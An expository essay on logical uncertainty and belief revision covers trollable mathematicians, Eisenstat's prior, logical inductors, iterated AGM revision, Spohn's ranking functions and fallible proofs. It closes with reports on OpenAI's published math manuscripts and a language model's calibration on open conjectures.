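Shared vocabulary is an easier test to carry out. No inconsistent kernel can split into two groups of sentences with no atomic sentences in common. If it did, each group would be consistent on its own, and we could combine an assignment that makes the first group true with one that makes the second true. So if the robot follows shared vocabulary from the input until it finds nothing further, it has certainly retrieved every kernel that contains the input. But a few common terms may connect almost all of a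 large base, and then the robot has to retrieve nearly everything.

An agent that stops early may also choose a worse repair. In the example with John, Pedro and Ana, an agent that has not yet retrieved the beliefs about Ana might delete Pedro's birthplace and later have to delete John's too, when deleting John's alone would have been enough. It could restore Pedro's birthplace if it had kept a record of the deletion, but it would then have to check again for conflicts.

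The objection therefore shows that local repair is unreliable, but it does not favour global consistency as a policy for an agent that can't achieve it, because such an agent will have undetected conflicts whichever theory it follows. To decide whether to keep searching for conflicts or act, the agent needs to know how likely a serious conflict is to remain after a search of a given length. "These beliefs are consistent" is a logical claim that the agent has neither proved nor refuted, so a policy of local repair also has to specify how confident the agent should be in such claims.

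## Does the order in which proofs and observations arrive matter?

An agent that must stop thinking and act can use only the proofs and reports it has received by then. If proofs and reports had arrived in a different order, the agent would have had a different selection to use and might have acted differently. Theories of logical uncertainty differ on how to limit this effect, as do theories of belief revision.

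### Steering an agent with true theorems

Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to φ and to each of the sentences ψ1, ψ2, ψ3 and so on, and treats them all as independent. As in the earlier example with A and B, a proof that φ implies ψ1 removes the case in which φ is true and ψ1 is false, which lowers the probability of φ to 1/3. A proof that not-φ implies ψ1 would instead have removed the case in which both are false, raising the probability of φ to 2/3.

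If ψ1 is a theorem, both implications are theorems too, because every sentence implies a theorem. Somebody who knows that all the ψs are theorems can therefore choose which way to push the agent at each step. Each proof that φ implies a new ψ halves the odds on φ, and each proof that not-φ implies a new ψ doubles them:

| Next proof shown | Odds on φ | Probability of φ |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
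| φ → ψ1 | 1 : 2 | 1/3 |
| φ → ψ2 | 1 : 4 | 1/5 |
| φ → ψ3 | 1 : 8 | 1/9 |
| ¬φ → ψ4 | 1 : 4 | 1/5 |
| ¬φ → ψ5 | 1 : 2 | 1/3 |
| ¬φ → ψ6 | 1 : 1 | 1/2 |
| ¬φ → ψ7 | 2 : 1 | 2/3 |

Every proof in the table is correct. If the agent had seen proofs of the ψs themselves, its probability for φ would have stayed at 1/2. Shuffling the seven proofs would not change the final probability of 2/3, because conditioning on a fixed set of sentences gives the same result in any order. But no agent sees all the theorems, so the order determines which ones it has seen when it must act.

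Demski calls a mathematician "trollable" if somebody can do this without limit. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, a strange consequence of the axiom of choice that may make people doubt the axiom when they first learn of it. He also shows that the trick does not depend on finding independent sentences. It works on any agent whose probabilities

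- can be calculated by a program;
- are coherent as far as propositional logic is concerned;
- are above zero for every theorem of PA;
- change by conditioning on the theorems the agent sees.

For any sentence φ that such an agent is unsure about, somebody can choose theorems that push its probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like. The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, goes as follows:

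1. No program can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence while always giving some answer to the rest.
2. The rule "answer yes if P(t | φ) is above 1/2" must therefore go wrong somewhere. Either some theorem gets 1/2 or less, or some refutable sentence gets more than 1/2, and then its negation is a theorem that gets less than 1/2.
3. So there is always a theorem t with P(t | φ) ≤ 1/2. Showing the agent that φ implies t removes at least half of φ's support and at least halves the odds on φ.
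4. The agent's new probabilities meet the same conditions, so the trick works again. Starting from ¬φ instead pushes the agent the other way.

If φ is undecidable, its probability can swing back and forth forever. If somebody eventually proves or refutes φ, the swings stop, but until then the agent may be almost certain of the wrong answer.

Garber's device of treating "φ implies ψ" as a separate sentence may not avoid this result, because Demski proves a similar one for an agent that conditions on a theorem's being provable rather than on the theorem itself. Unlike the proof above, Demski's version assumes that the agent's beliefs obey a particular logic of provability, an assumption that Demski later calls "highly questionable" in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*.

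A more promising objection, which Demski heard at MIRI, is that the agent ignores where its information comes from. Suppose the agent knows that its informant checks whether ψ1 is a theorem and, if so, always presents the result as "φ implies ψ1". When the agent sees this proof, it learns that ψ1 is a theorem. That was equally likely whether or not φ was true, so the probability of φ should stay at 1/2.

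However, the agent gains little by merely predicting which theorems will come next. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski considers an informant who goes through all the theorems y1, y2, y3 and so on in a fixed order, and shows the agent that some undecidable φ implies each of them. This takes no cunning and much less computing power than the agent may have. The odds on φ shrink by the factor

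P(y1 | φ) × P(y2 | φ, y1) × P(y3 | φ, y1, y2) × …

This product is the probability, given φ, that all the theorems of arithmetic are true together. No computable distribution can make that probability positive, so an agent with computable beliefs cannot become confident of the coming theorems quickly enough to keep the product above zero. The agent is safe only from theorems it has already proved for itself. Demski's main worry is therefore the agent's own search for proofs, which may find theorems in a misleading order without anybody intending it.

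### Eisenstat's prior

The agent in that argument predicts the theorems but conditions only on their being true. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids unlimited steering by conditioning on the fact that a particular sentence was the next to arrive. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*:

1. Fix a distribution μ that gives every sentence some chance of being drawn.
2. Draw sentences one at a time, and reject any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone.
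3. Treat the resulting list as the order in which the world reveals truths. The probability of φ is the chance that φ appears anywhere on the list.
4. When the nth proof arrives, condition on "the nth sentence on the list is this one".

The first two steps are Demski's random theories with a weaker consistency check that a program can carry out. The fourth step, which is new, adds the proved sentence to the list and continues the random draws from there. In the earlier example with the four sentences A, ¬A, B and ¬B, this determines whether A gets a probability of 3/8 or 1/3.

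As long as the proofs so far have not settled φ, either φ or its negation could be the next sentence drawn. So, whatever the agent has seen,

μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ)

Suppose μ gives 0.1 each to φ and ¬φ, and spreads almost all the rest evenly over a huge number of ψs and their negations. The agent then learns that φ implies every ψ. The next draw that settles φ will be φ itself (weight 0.1), ¬φ (0.1) or the negation of some ψ (0.4), so the probability of φ falls from 1/2 to about 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. The agent in the table would have become practically certain that φ was false.

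The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the agent eventually sees, not on their order. For any φ, there is a finite set of sentences large enough that the random draws will almost certainly reach φ or its negation before leaving the set. Once the agent has seen all the logical relations within that set that it will ever see, later proofs can barely change the probability of φ. If the agent eventually sees every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with respect to PA.

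The protection is weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a value above any given threshold. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, points out that the probabilities of all the others can still move almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, the lower bound on the probability of a fifty-symbol sentence is about 10^−15.

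The consistency check also takes the usual exponential time, and it leaves the agent with no uncertainty about propositional formulas, even those that are hard to evaluate. The agent doesn't learn that somebody is choosing its proofs. It still expects the next sentence to come from μ, however one-sided the selection has been.

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to repair the last two defects by having the agent learn rules about which lists of sentences are acceptable. The agent draws programs that accept or reject lists within a time limit, and discards those that reject what it has seen. But some useful rules can eventually forbid both a sentence and its negation. The agent then becomes almost certain that the rule will stop holding, and the post only sketches a remedy. Eisenstat's result shows that a computable Bayesian agent can avoid being steered without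 limit, but its guarantee would be little help to an agent that is considering a long conjecture and learning from a biased informant.

### Convergence in a logical inductor

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues describe another kind of agent, which is not exactly Bayesian. It assigns new probabilities to sentences each day as a slow procedure, called a deductive process, adds proved sentences to a list. Traders, which are betting strategies, buy and sell sentences at these probabilities. A sequence of probabilities is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it, which would mean that the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard.

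Suppose the order of the proofs made the probability of φ keep falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever. A trader could buy a ticket that pays one dollar if φ is true at each low point and sell it at the next high point, making at least 20 cents each time. Its winnings would grow without limit, so the swings must eventually stop. This argument applies to every sentence and to any order of proofs that a program could generate.

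The definition of a logical inductor does not limit in advance how many times the probability of φ can swing. Ten swings would earn the trader only a few dollars, and the definition allows a logical inductor to lose that much. The probability may therefore be badly wrong on the day the agent has to act. The definition also allows the limit for an undecidable sentence to depend on the order of the proofs, whereas Eisenstat's prior rules this out.

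A logical inductor that meets many similar conjectures can learn to correct for a biased source of evidence, whereas Eisenstat's prior has no comparable way to learn. Suppose the deductive process tends to release the evidence against such conjectures first, but later proves most of them. A trader can then profit by buying whenever their probabilities dip. If an efficient trader can detect this pattern, the inductor must eventually correct for it. This correction does not help with a single important conjecture unlike any the inductor has seen settled.

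### The second revision

The AGM postulates have little to say about order because they concern one revision at a time. Each belief set has its own ranking of possible worlds, and nothing connects the ranking for K with the ranking for K * φ. *Belief Revision*, by Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern, derives one restriction. If ψ is consistent with K * φ, then

(K * φ) * ψ = K * (φ ∧ ψ)

But if the second report contradicts what the agent believes after the first, the agent may use any ranking that fits its current beliefs. A robot that is told that the pump is running, and then that it is not, could form an entirely new belief about the gauge.

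In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that revision should change the agent's ranking as well as its beliefs. They added four postulates for an agent that learns α and then β:

- C1: if β implies α, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had after learning β alone.
- C2: if β implies ¬α, the same is true.
- C3: if the agent would believe α after learning β alone, it believes α after learning both.
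- C4: if the agent would not reject α after learning β alone, it does not reject α after learning both.

*Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) gives the equivalent conditions on rankings. When the agent learns α, the worlds where α is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds where it is false. If a world where α is true was ahead of one where it is false, it stays ahead, and if the two were level, the world where α is true does not fall behind.

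*Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) notes that many AGM methods violate these postulates when an agent applies them repeatedly. Booth and Meyer found a gap in Darwiche and Pearl's version of AGM. An agent that learns p and one that learns "not not p" must have the same beliefs afterwards, but their rankings can differ, so they could disagree after the next report. Booth and Meyer add a postulate to prevent this.

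Delgrande and Schaub, in *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change*, define a revision method that satisfies none of the four postulates, and argue that it should not have to. To illustrate their objection to C1, suppose an agent believes that Ann is not at a party, learns that Ann or Bob is there, and concludes that Bob is. If it then learns that Ann is there after all, C1 requires it to drop its belief about Bob, but their method keeps it. C1 seems right in this case, since the agent believed Bob was there only because it thought Ann was not.

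Their objection to C2 is better. Somebody sees a distant bird and comes to believe that it is red and flies. On a closer look, the bird is yellow. "The bird is not red" contradicts "the bird is red and flies", so under C2 the observer must also forget having learned that it flies. This would be reasonable if both claims came from one unreliable witness, but not if the observer saw the bird in flight. C2 would not have required the loss if the two claims had arrived as separate reports, so the outcome depends on how the information is divided into reports.

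### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

The postulates still leave a choice of methods. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) names three as the main ones in the literature:

- In natural revision, due to Craig Boutilier, the agent moves only the most plausible worlds in which the new information is true to the front. It leaves the order of the others unchanged.
- In lexicographic revision, due to Abhaya Nayak, the agent moves every world in which the information is true ahead of every world in which it is false.
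- In restrained revision, which Booth and Meyer introduced, the agent does the same as in natural revision, but also breaks ties in favour of worlds in which the information is true.

Suppose a robot believes that two valves, north and south, are both closed. It thinks that either could just as easily be open, and that both being open is less likely still. The valves do not move, and the robot receives three reports:

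1. The north sensor reports that the north valve is closed.
2. The south sensor reports that the south valve is closed.
3. A flow meter shows that at least one valve is open.

The table shows the ranking of worlds before the first report and after the second, with the most plausible world at 0. It also shows what the robot believes after the third report.

| World | At the start | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
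|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only north closed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only south closed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both open | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Belief after the third report | | One is closed, but not which | Only north is closed | Only south is closed |

Under natural revision, the sensor reports have no effect because the robot already believed them. Under restrained revision, the first report breaks the tie in favour of the north valve, and the second cannot reverse an order that is now strict. Under lexicographic revision, the second report moves both worlds with a closed south valve ahead of the others, so the later report takes priority.

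All three methods satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. If the sensors are equally reliable, natural revision gives the most sensible answer here, but only by luck. If only the north sensor had reported, the robot would still have had no opinion about which valve was open, even though it had evidence about one of them. *Belief Revision* similarly points out that hearing something we already believe can make us hold on to it more firmly later.

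Booth and Meyer reject natural revision because an agent using it completely ignores a report if the next one contradicts its beliefs. They call methods that avoid this and meet the other requirements "admissible". Of these, restrained revision changes the ranking least and lexicographic revision changes it most. But in the valve example, both make the robot's conclusion depend on which sensor reported first.

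### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions, which he published in 1988, let the agent take account of the strength of each report. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, with 0 for the most plausible, and the rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Belief Revision with Uncertain Inputs in the Possibilistic Setting*, state Spohn's rule for learning A with strength n. The new rank of a world w is

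κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w

κ(w) − κ(¬A) + n if A is false in w

The best world in which A is true therefore gets rank 0, and the best world in which A is false gets rank n. Within each group, the differences between ranks stay the same.

Suppose the north sensor's report has strength 3 and the south sensor's has strength 2. After both reports, "only north closed" has rank 2, "only south closed" has rank 3 and "both open" has rank 5. After the flow meter's reading, the robot believes that only the north valve is closed. The ranks are the same if the south sensor reports first. If both reports have strength 2, the two worlds tie at rank 2 and the robot suspends judgement. If only the north sensor reports, the robot trusts it. Unlike the three earlier methods, this method gives a sensible answer in every version of the example.

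Order can still matter under Spohn's rule, because the strength of an input sets how firmly the robot believes it afterwards, whatever the robot believed before. If the robot learns with strength 3 that the north valve is closed, and then learns it again with strength 1, it ends up believing it with strength 1. In the reverse order, it ends up believing it with strength 3. Dubois and Prade call such inputs constraints and distinguish them from unreliable reports. Under their rule for unreliable reports, a weak report leaves a stronger belief as firm as it was.

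A third possibility is to add n to the rank of every world that the report contradicts, then lower all the ranks equally so that the lowest is 0. Two reports of the same fact then reinforce each other, and their order doesn't matter because numbers can be added in any order. But this treats the reports as independent evidence, so a robot that read the same faulty sensor a hundred times would become extremely confident. Each version also requires someone to supply the strength n of each report.

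### What an observation is

Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that postulates cannot settle these questions until we say what it means to observe something. In the first of two cases they describe, the agent's sensors are reliable and it knows whatever it observes. It can then never observe φ and later ¬φ, as long as both concern the same unchanging fact. The reports about the valves could not all occur, since they cannot all be true. The agent discards the worlds each observation rules out, as in Bayesian conditioning, so the order of the observations does not affect which worlds remain.

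On the second view, an agent weighs an observation against what it already believes. A scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She will probably not give up her theory after one trial, though she might after many. The success postulate fails on this view, and a theory of belief revision has to specify how to combine the strength of the observation with the strength of the old belief.

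Friedman and Halpern also suggest a way to handle unreliable sensors within the first approach. The robot can treat "the north sensor reads closed" as something it knows and "the north valve is closed" as something it infers. The three readings are then consistent, and the robot can consider which instrument is most likely to be wrong.

The arrival of a report can itself be informative. Friedman and Halpern point out in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision normally assumes that observing φ gives the agent no information except that it should believe φ. In their counterexample, a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston may also learn that cable television is available in Nepal. Similarly, an agent that sees a proof of "φ implies ψ" may learn more than the implication if it can work out why somebody showed it that proof.

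### Order that carries information

Some order effects are reasonable. If a technician reports that a valve is closed and then returns to say that she had looked at the wrong valve, the second report should override the first because she made it with better information. A second look at a bird from closer up deserves more trust for the same reason. But if a robot polls the north sensor before the south one only because it comes first on a list, the order is not evidence about the valves.

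We can separate the two cases by writing the time and source of each report into its content and then shuffling the order in which the agent receives the reports. The technician's correction remains a correction even if the agent reads it first. Any change in the agent's final beliefs must then come from the order of delivery. Such a change is a fault unless the order is evidence about the source. Theorems do not go out of date, so the order of proofs can be evidence only about who selected them or the search that found them.

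AGM alone cannot distinguish a correction from a conflicting reading by a second sensor, because a belief set does not determine how the agent should treat a second conflicting report. Lexicographic revision always favours the later report, which is right for corrections but wrong when the agent is polling two sensors. Ranking functions can represent the difference if the designer gives a correction greater strength than the report it corrects and gives the two sensors' reports equal strength. A truth maintenance system can store the correction as a reason to disbelieve the first report.

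An agent that conditions on proved theorems in the ordinary way ignores how it came to see the proofs. A heuristic estimator ignores the order of its arguments, but it also ignores how somebody selected them. An agent that uses Eisenstat's prior does condition on what arrives and when, but it assumes a fixed kind of source. A logical inductor can learn about its source from experience. The most direct solution would be a Bayesian agent with a realistic model of whoever chooses its proofs, but Demski writes that he has not found a good way to build one.

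## Can an agent give up a mistaken belief about logic?

Correct proofs can mislead an agent if they arrive in a bad order, but an agent may also accept a wrong proof. Suppose an agent checks that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and concludes that 91 is prime. Later, it multiplies 7 by 13 and gets 91. It should give up its belief, but several of the theories discussed so far cannot describe this change.

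The agent may also have believed something true because of a flawed proof. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a gap in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976, so Kempe's readers had believed something true. But anyone who read Heawood's paper in 1890 had good reason to stop being certain that four colours were enough.

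### Certainty and conditioning

An agent that is certain of φ cannot become less certain by conditioning. If P(φ) = 1, then for any evidence E with a probability above zero,

P(φ | E) = P(φ and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1

This is harmless for an agent that is coherent with respect to arithmetic, since it gives "91 is prime" probability 0 from the start. But the agents that Hacking and Garber describe need to respect only the logical relations they know about, so they can be certain that 91 is prime. Suppose such an agent is also certain that no prime is the product of two smaller numbers. It must then give probability 0 to "7 × 13 = 91". If it later does the multiplication, conditioning on the result requires dividing by zero, so it gets no new probabilities.

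Under Cromwell's law, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named, only logical truths and falsehoods should get probabilities of 1 and 0. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the law to logical uncertainty by reserving these probabilities for sentences with a proof or disproof. The agent mistakenly thinks it has proved that 91 is prime, so it would give that sentence probability 1, and conditioning on new evidence could not then lower it.

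A stricter rule would keep the probability of even proved sentences slightly below 1. An agent that was 99.9% sure of each of a thousand independent steps would then be only 37% sure that they were all correct. This is reasonable for a long calculation that nobody has checked, but the agent needs a way to become more confident when somebody checks it.

### Closed belief sets

AGM has an advantage over conditioning because an AGM agent can accept a sentence it firmly believed to be false, but only if the agent's logic neither proves nor refutes that sentence. Suppose the logic includes arithmetic, so that Cn(X) contains everything that follows from X together with the axioms of PA. Every belief set then contains "91 is not prime". An agent that also believed 91 is prime would have to believe every sentence, so no belief set can represent somebody whose only mistake is about 91.

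If a teacher tells the agent that 91 is prime, the success postulate makes it believe every sentence. It can return to a consistent belief set by contraction, but the set of all sentences doesn't show which beliefs to restore.

Contraction also fails in Kempe's case, because an AGM agent cannot give up a logical truth. If the agent's logic is strong enough to prove the four-colour theorem, the agent must keep believing the theorem after reading Heawood's paper.

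Moving the axioms of PA from the logic into the belief set doesn't help with 91, since they still refute "91 is prime". A designer could instead treat "91 is prime" and "7 × 13 = 91" as atomic sentences of propositional logic. The agent could then correct its mistake just as the robot revises its beliefs about the pump. But it would know only the arithmetic somebody had told it, and it still couldn't doubt a long tautology after finding an error in its proof.

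### A deductive process that releases a mistake

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining the deductive process as a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database. The process never withdraws a sentence, because each day's set of proved sentences, Dₙ, contains the previous day's set. If a faulty proof got through and the process released "91 is prime", that sentence would remain in every later set.

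If the released sentences never contradict one another, a logical inductor must become certain of the mistaken claim that 91 is prime. Otherwise, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying shares in that claim for less than a dollar.

If the process does eventually release a contradiction, such as "91 is not prime", the definition of a logical inductor no longer restricts the agent's probabilities. The following argument is a derivation from the definition of exploitation, not one of the results that Garrabrant and colleagues list:

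1. A trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth is bounded below but not above. On day n, we calculate this net worth in every plausible world, meaning every world that obeys propositional logic and makes all the sentences in Dₙ true.
2. Let m be the first day on which Dₘ is contradictory in propositional logic. No world makes all of Dₘ true, and every later set contains Dₘ, so there are no plausible worlds from day m onwards.
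3. Only the days before m therefore count. By then, the trader has bought and sold finite amounts of finitely many sentences, so its net worth can take only finitely many values and is bounded above.
4. It follows that no trader can exploit the agent, whatever its probabilities are.

If the theory is inconsistent, any computable sequence of probabilities counts as a logical inductor, including one that gives "1 + 1 = 3" a probability of 0.99 every day. This does not contradict the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, who assume a consistent theory when they prove that logical inductors have properties such as convergence and good calibration. Their algorithm might still produce sensible probabilities after a contradiction, but the fact that it was a logical inductor would not be evidence that it did.

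The process could instead release reports, such as "the checker accepted a proof that 91 is prime". These reports remain consistent with one another even when the theorems they mention contradict each other. But then something else that is free of contradictions would have to settle the traders' bets on whether 91 is prime.

### Explicit beliefs

A belief base can contain "91 is prime" as an ordinary sentence alongside thousands of correct ones. When the agent works out 7 × 13, it can trace the contradiction to three sentences:

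- 91 is prime.
- 7 × 13 = 91.
- No prime is the product of two smaller numbers.

An agent that believes 91 is prime can delete that belief after calculating that 7 × 13 = 91. Suppose it had used the belief to conclude that 1,001, which is 11 × 91, is the product of exactly two primes. If it recorded that this conclusion depended on the belief, it can delete the conclusion too. Choosing what to delete is easy here because the agent can quickly repeat the multiplication. If a long calculation supported each side, the agent would have to judge which calculation was more likely to contain an error.

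The formal theory of kernels fits this case less well than it seems to. If the logic includes arithmetic, "91 is prime" is an inconsistent kernel by itself, so the agent must delete it before doing any multiplication. Deleting it is right, but only an agent that already knew that 91 is not prime could follow the instruction. The theory gives the wrong answer in Kempe's case, because a logical truth follows from the empty set. Its only kernel is therefore empty, and contraction removes nothing.

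A designer can avoid both problems by counting only the consequences that the agent's own rules yield, as Doyle's system does. If the agent believes the four-colour theorem only because of Kempe's proof, it can delete that reason and stop believing the theorem, even though the theorem is true.

### Sentences that are true in the same worlds

The truths of arithmetic are true in every possible world, so theories based on possible worlds usually treat them all alike. In a hyperintensional theory, an agent can believe one sentence and not another even though they are true in the same possible worlds. Özgün and Berto, in *Dynamic Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, do this by giving every sentence a topic. Their agent believes φ if and only if

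- φ is true in all the worlds the agent considers most plausible;
- the agent has grasped the topic of φ.

The words "and", "or" and "not" add nothing to a sentence's topic, so "Bob is tall and handsome" and "Bob is tall or handsome" have the same topic, Bob's height and looks. Someone who knows basic arithmetic but has never encountered equations such as xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing Fermat's last theorem.

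But once she learns what the theorem is about, she believes it immediately, without a proof. Similarly, anyone who understands multiplication and primes believes that 91 is not prime. Nobody can believe that 91 is prime, because it is not prime in any possible world. Özgün and Berto acknowledge that their agents have unlimited computing power, and say that limits on time and memory are perhaps the most compelling reason real agents are not omniscient.

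Related work relaxes other parts of AGM. Berto's *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision* (2019) describes agents who need not believe everything after learning something inconsistent. Souza and Wassermann's *Belief Contraction in Non-classical logics as Hyperintensional Belief Change* (2021) proposes hyperintensional change as a general framework for contraction in logics such as Horn logic.

A model that uses worlds can represent the mistake about 91 only if it includes a world in which 91 is prime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes Jago's proposal to admit impossible worlds only if they are not obviously impossible. A rational agent might then leave open that Fermat's last theorem is false, but not that 0 = 1. The mistaken agent could rank a world in which 91 is prime as the most plausible, then rank a different world highest after multiplying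 7 by 13.

The encyclopedia also mentions the worry that a proof's length may not be a good measure of how obvious its conclusion is. The example of 91 supports this worry, because a single multiplication shows that 91 is not prime, yet someone who would never believe that 0 = 1 could easily believe that 91 is prime.

### Proofs as fallible evidence

An agent can avoid becoming certain by conditioning on the appearance of a proof instead of on the theorem itself. Suppose it gives a conjecture a probability of 0.3. It expects somebody to claim a proof within a year with probability 0.2 if the conjecture is true and 0.01 if it is false. After such a claim,

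P(true | claimed proof) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90

The agent can come down again if it finds an error. How far it should come down depends on how often faulty proofs appear for true conjectures. If the axioms are true, every proof of a false conjecture is faulty, so the agent already gives a faulty proof a probability of 0.01 in that case. The probability of 0.2 covers both correct and faulty proofs of a true conjecture, and the agent could divide it in different ways:

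| Probability of a faulty proof if the conjecture is true | Probability of the conjecture after the agent finds the error |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.68 |

In the middle row, faulty proofs are equally common for true and false conjectures, so the agent's confidence in the conjecture returns to its initial level. In the last row, people who try to prove a true conjecture often get close, so even a failed proof is evidence for it. Kempe's work was a near miss of this kind, since Heawood used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough.

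Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, model the whole community of mathematicians as a fallible reasoner. They describe a randomised machine that keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. In each cycle, it adds questions, tries to answer them, and moves those it has answered to the list of claims. It may also remove old claims, though Wolpert and Kinney consider this extremely unlikely for real mathematicians. They suppose that the community's current confidence in an answer equals the probability that the machine would settle on that answer if it ran forever.

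They use the model to justify trusting a theorem more when several lines of reasoning support it. A new line of reasoning raises the theorem's probability if that reasoning is more likely to appear when the theorem is true than when the theorem is false. In the example above, a second, independent proof with the same likelihoods would raise the probability from 0.90 to about 0.994. A proof that relied on the same doubtful lemma as the first would raise it much less.

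Wolpert and Kinney's derivation contains a mistake. It equates the ratio of the two likelihoods with the odds on the theorem before the new argument appears. For the first proof in the example, the ratio is 20 to 1, but the odds beforehand are 3 to 7. Their conclusion is correct and does not depend on this step.

The model does not explain which claims the community should remove. It also assumes that present confidence matches the community's eventual verdicts, so it cannot represent mathematicians who trust their proofs too much. Wolpert and Kinney suggest an epistemic logic in which the laws of Boolean algebra hold only with some probability, but they leave it for future work.

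### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit.

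If an agent whose logic included arithmetic had put all 722 manuscripts into a belief set closed under deduction, a single false theorem of arithmetic among them would have made it believe every statement. An agent with a belief base could delete the three manuscripts and keep the rest, provided it had recorded which results depended on which.

The agent would also have to decide how much to trust results that no computer has checked. Three manuscripts, about 0.4% of the total, were withdrawn, but experts had had only a day to read them, so this is not an error rate. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math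 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The failures could help an agent estimate how often the model produces a convincing but faulty proof.

### Joining confidence and revision

A joint theory would let an agent have some confidence in an unproved sentence, become more confident when it sees a proof, and become less confident when it finds an error in the proof. The agent would then have to reconsider whatever it had concluded from that sentence. The theory would also need a standard of good reasoning that still applies to an agent that has accepted a contradiction. None of the theories discussed here does all of this.

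Friedman and Halpern unify part of the mathematics by replacing probabilities with plausibility values, which need not be numbers and may be only partially ordered. Probabilities and Spohn's ranking functions are special cases, and an agent revises its beliefs by conditioning its initial plausibilities on what it learns. But they require a set of possible worlds to be at least as plausible as any of its subsets. Every theorem then gets the highest value, as it does with coherent probabilities, so the agent is still logically omniscient unless we add impossible worlds.

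An agent could combine the two approaches more simply by keeping its original probabilities and a belief base of everything it has conditioned on. In an earlier example, an agent gave 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, and a proof that A implies B changed these to about 0.43 and 0.71. If the proof is faulty, further conditioning can't restore the case in which only A is true, because its probability is now 0. But the agent could delete the proof from its base and recalculate from its original probabilities, which would give 0.6 and 0.5 again. It would also have to redo every later calculation that used the proof, and it would still need a way to decide whether the mistake was in the proof or in the apparent refutation.

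## What tests of language models show

Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They will state a probability for an unproved conjecture, and they often change their answers when a user corrects them or gives them new evidence, so researchers can test how well they handle logical uncertainty and conflicting information. Such tests can show which mistakes models make and which ones training removes, but not how an agent ought to reason.

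### Confidence about open conjectures

The closest test of confidence in unsettled mathematics dates from August 2026. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling within a session or two. The model gave each conjecture a probability and then spent up to three weeks trying to prove or refute them. Khaitan and colleagues discarded eight conjectures that turned out to have been solved already and five with faulty statements. Of the remaining 87, the model resolved nine:

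| Stated probability of success | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated probability was 0.617, so a calibrated agent with these probabilities would have resolved about 54, but the model resolved only 9. Its average squared error was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time and about 0.09 for answering 0.1 every time.

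The language model's stated probabilities distinguished promising conjectures from hopeless ones to some extent, which a constant answer of 0.1 could not do. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The 17 conjectures that the model rated at 0.75 or above included four of its nine successes. An agent could use this information to choose which proofs to look for. A model of limited deduction discards it by putting all 87 conjectures under "neither proved nor refuted".

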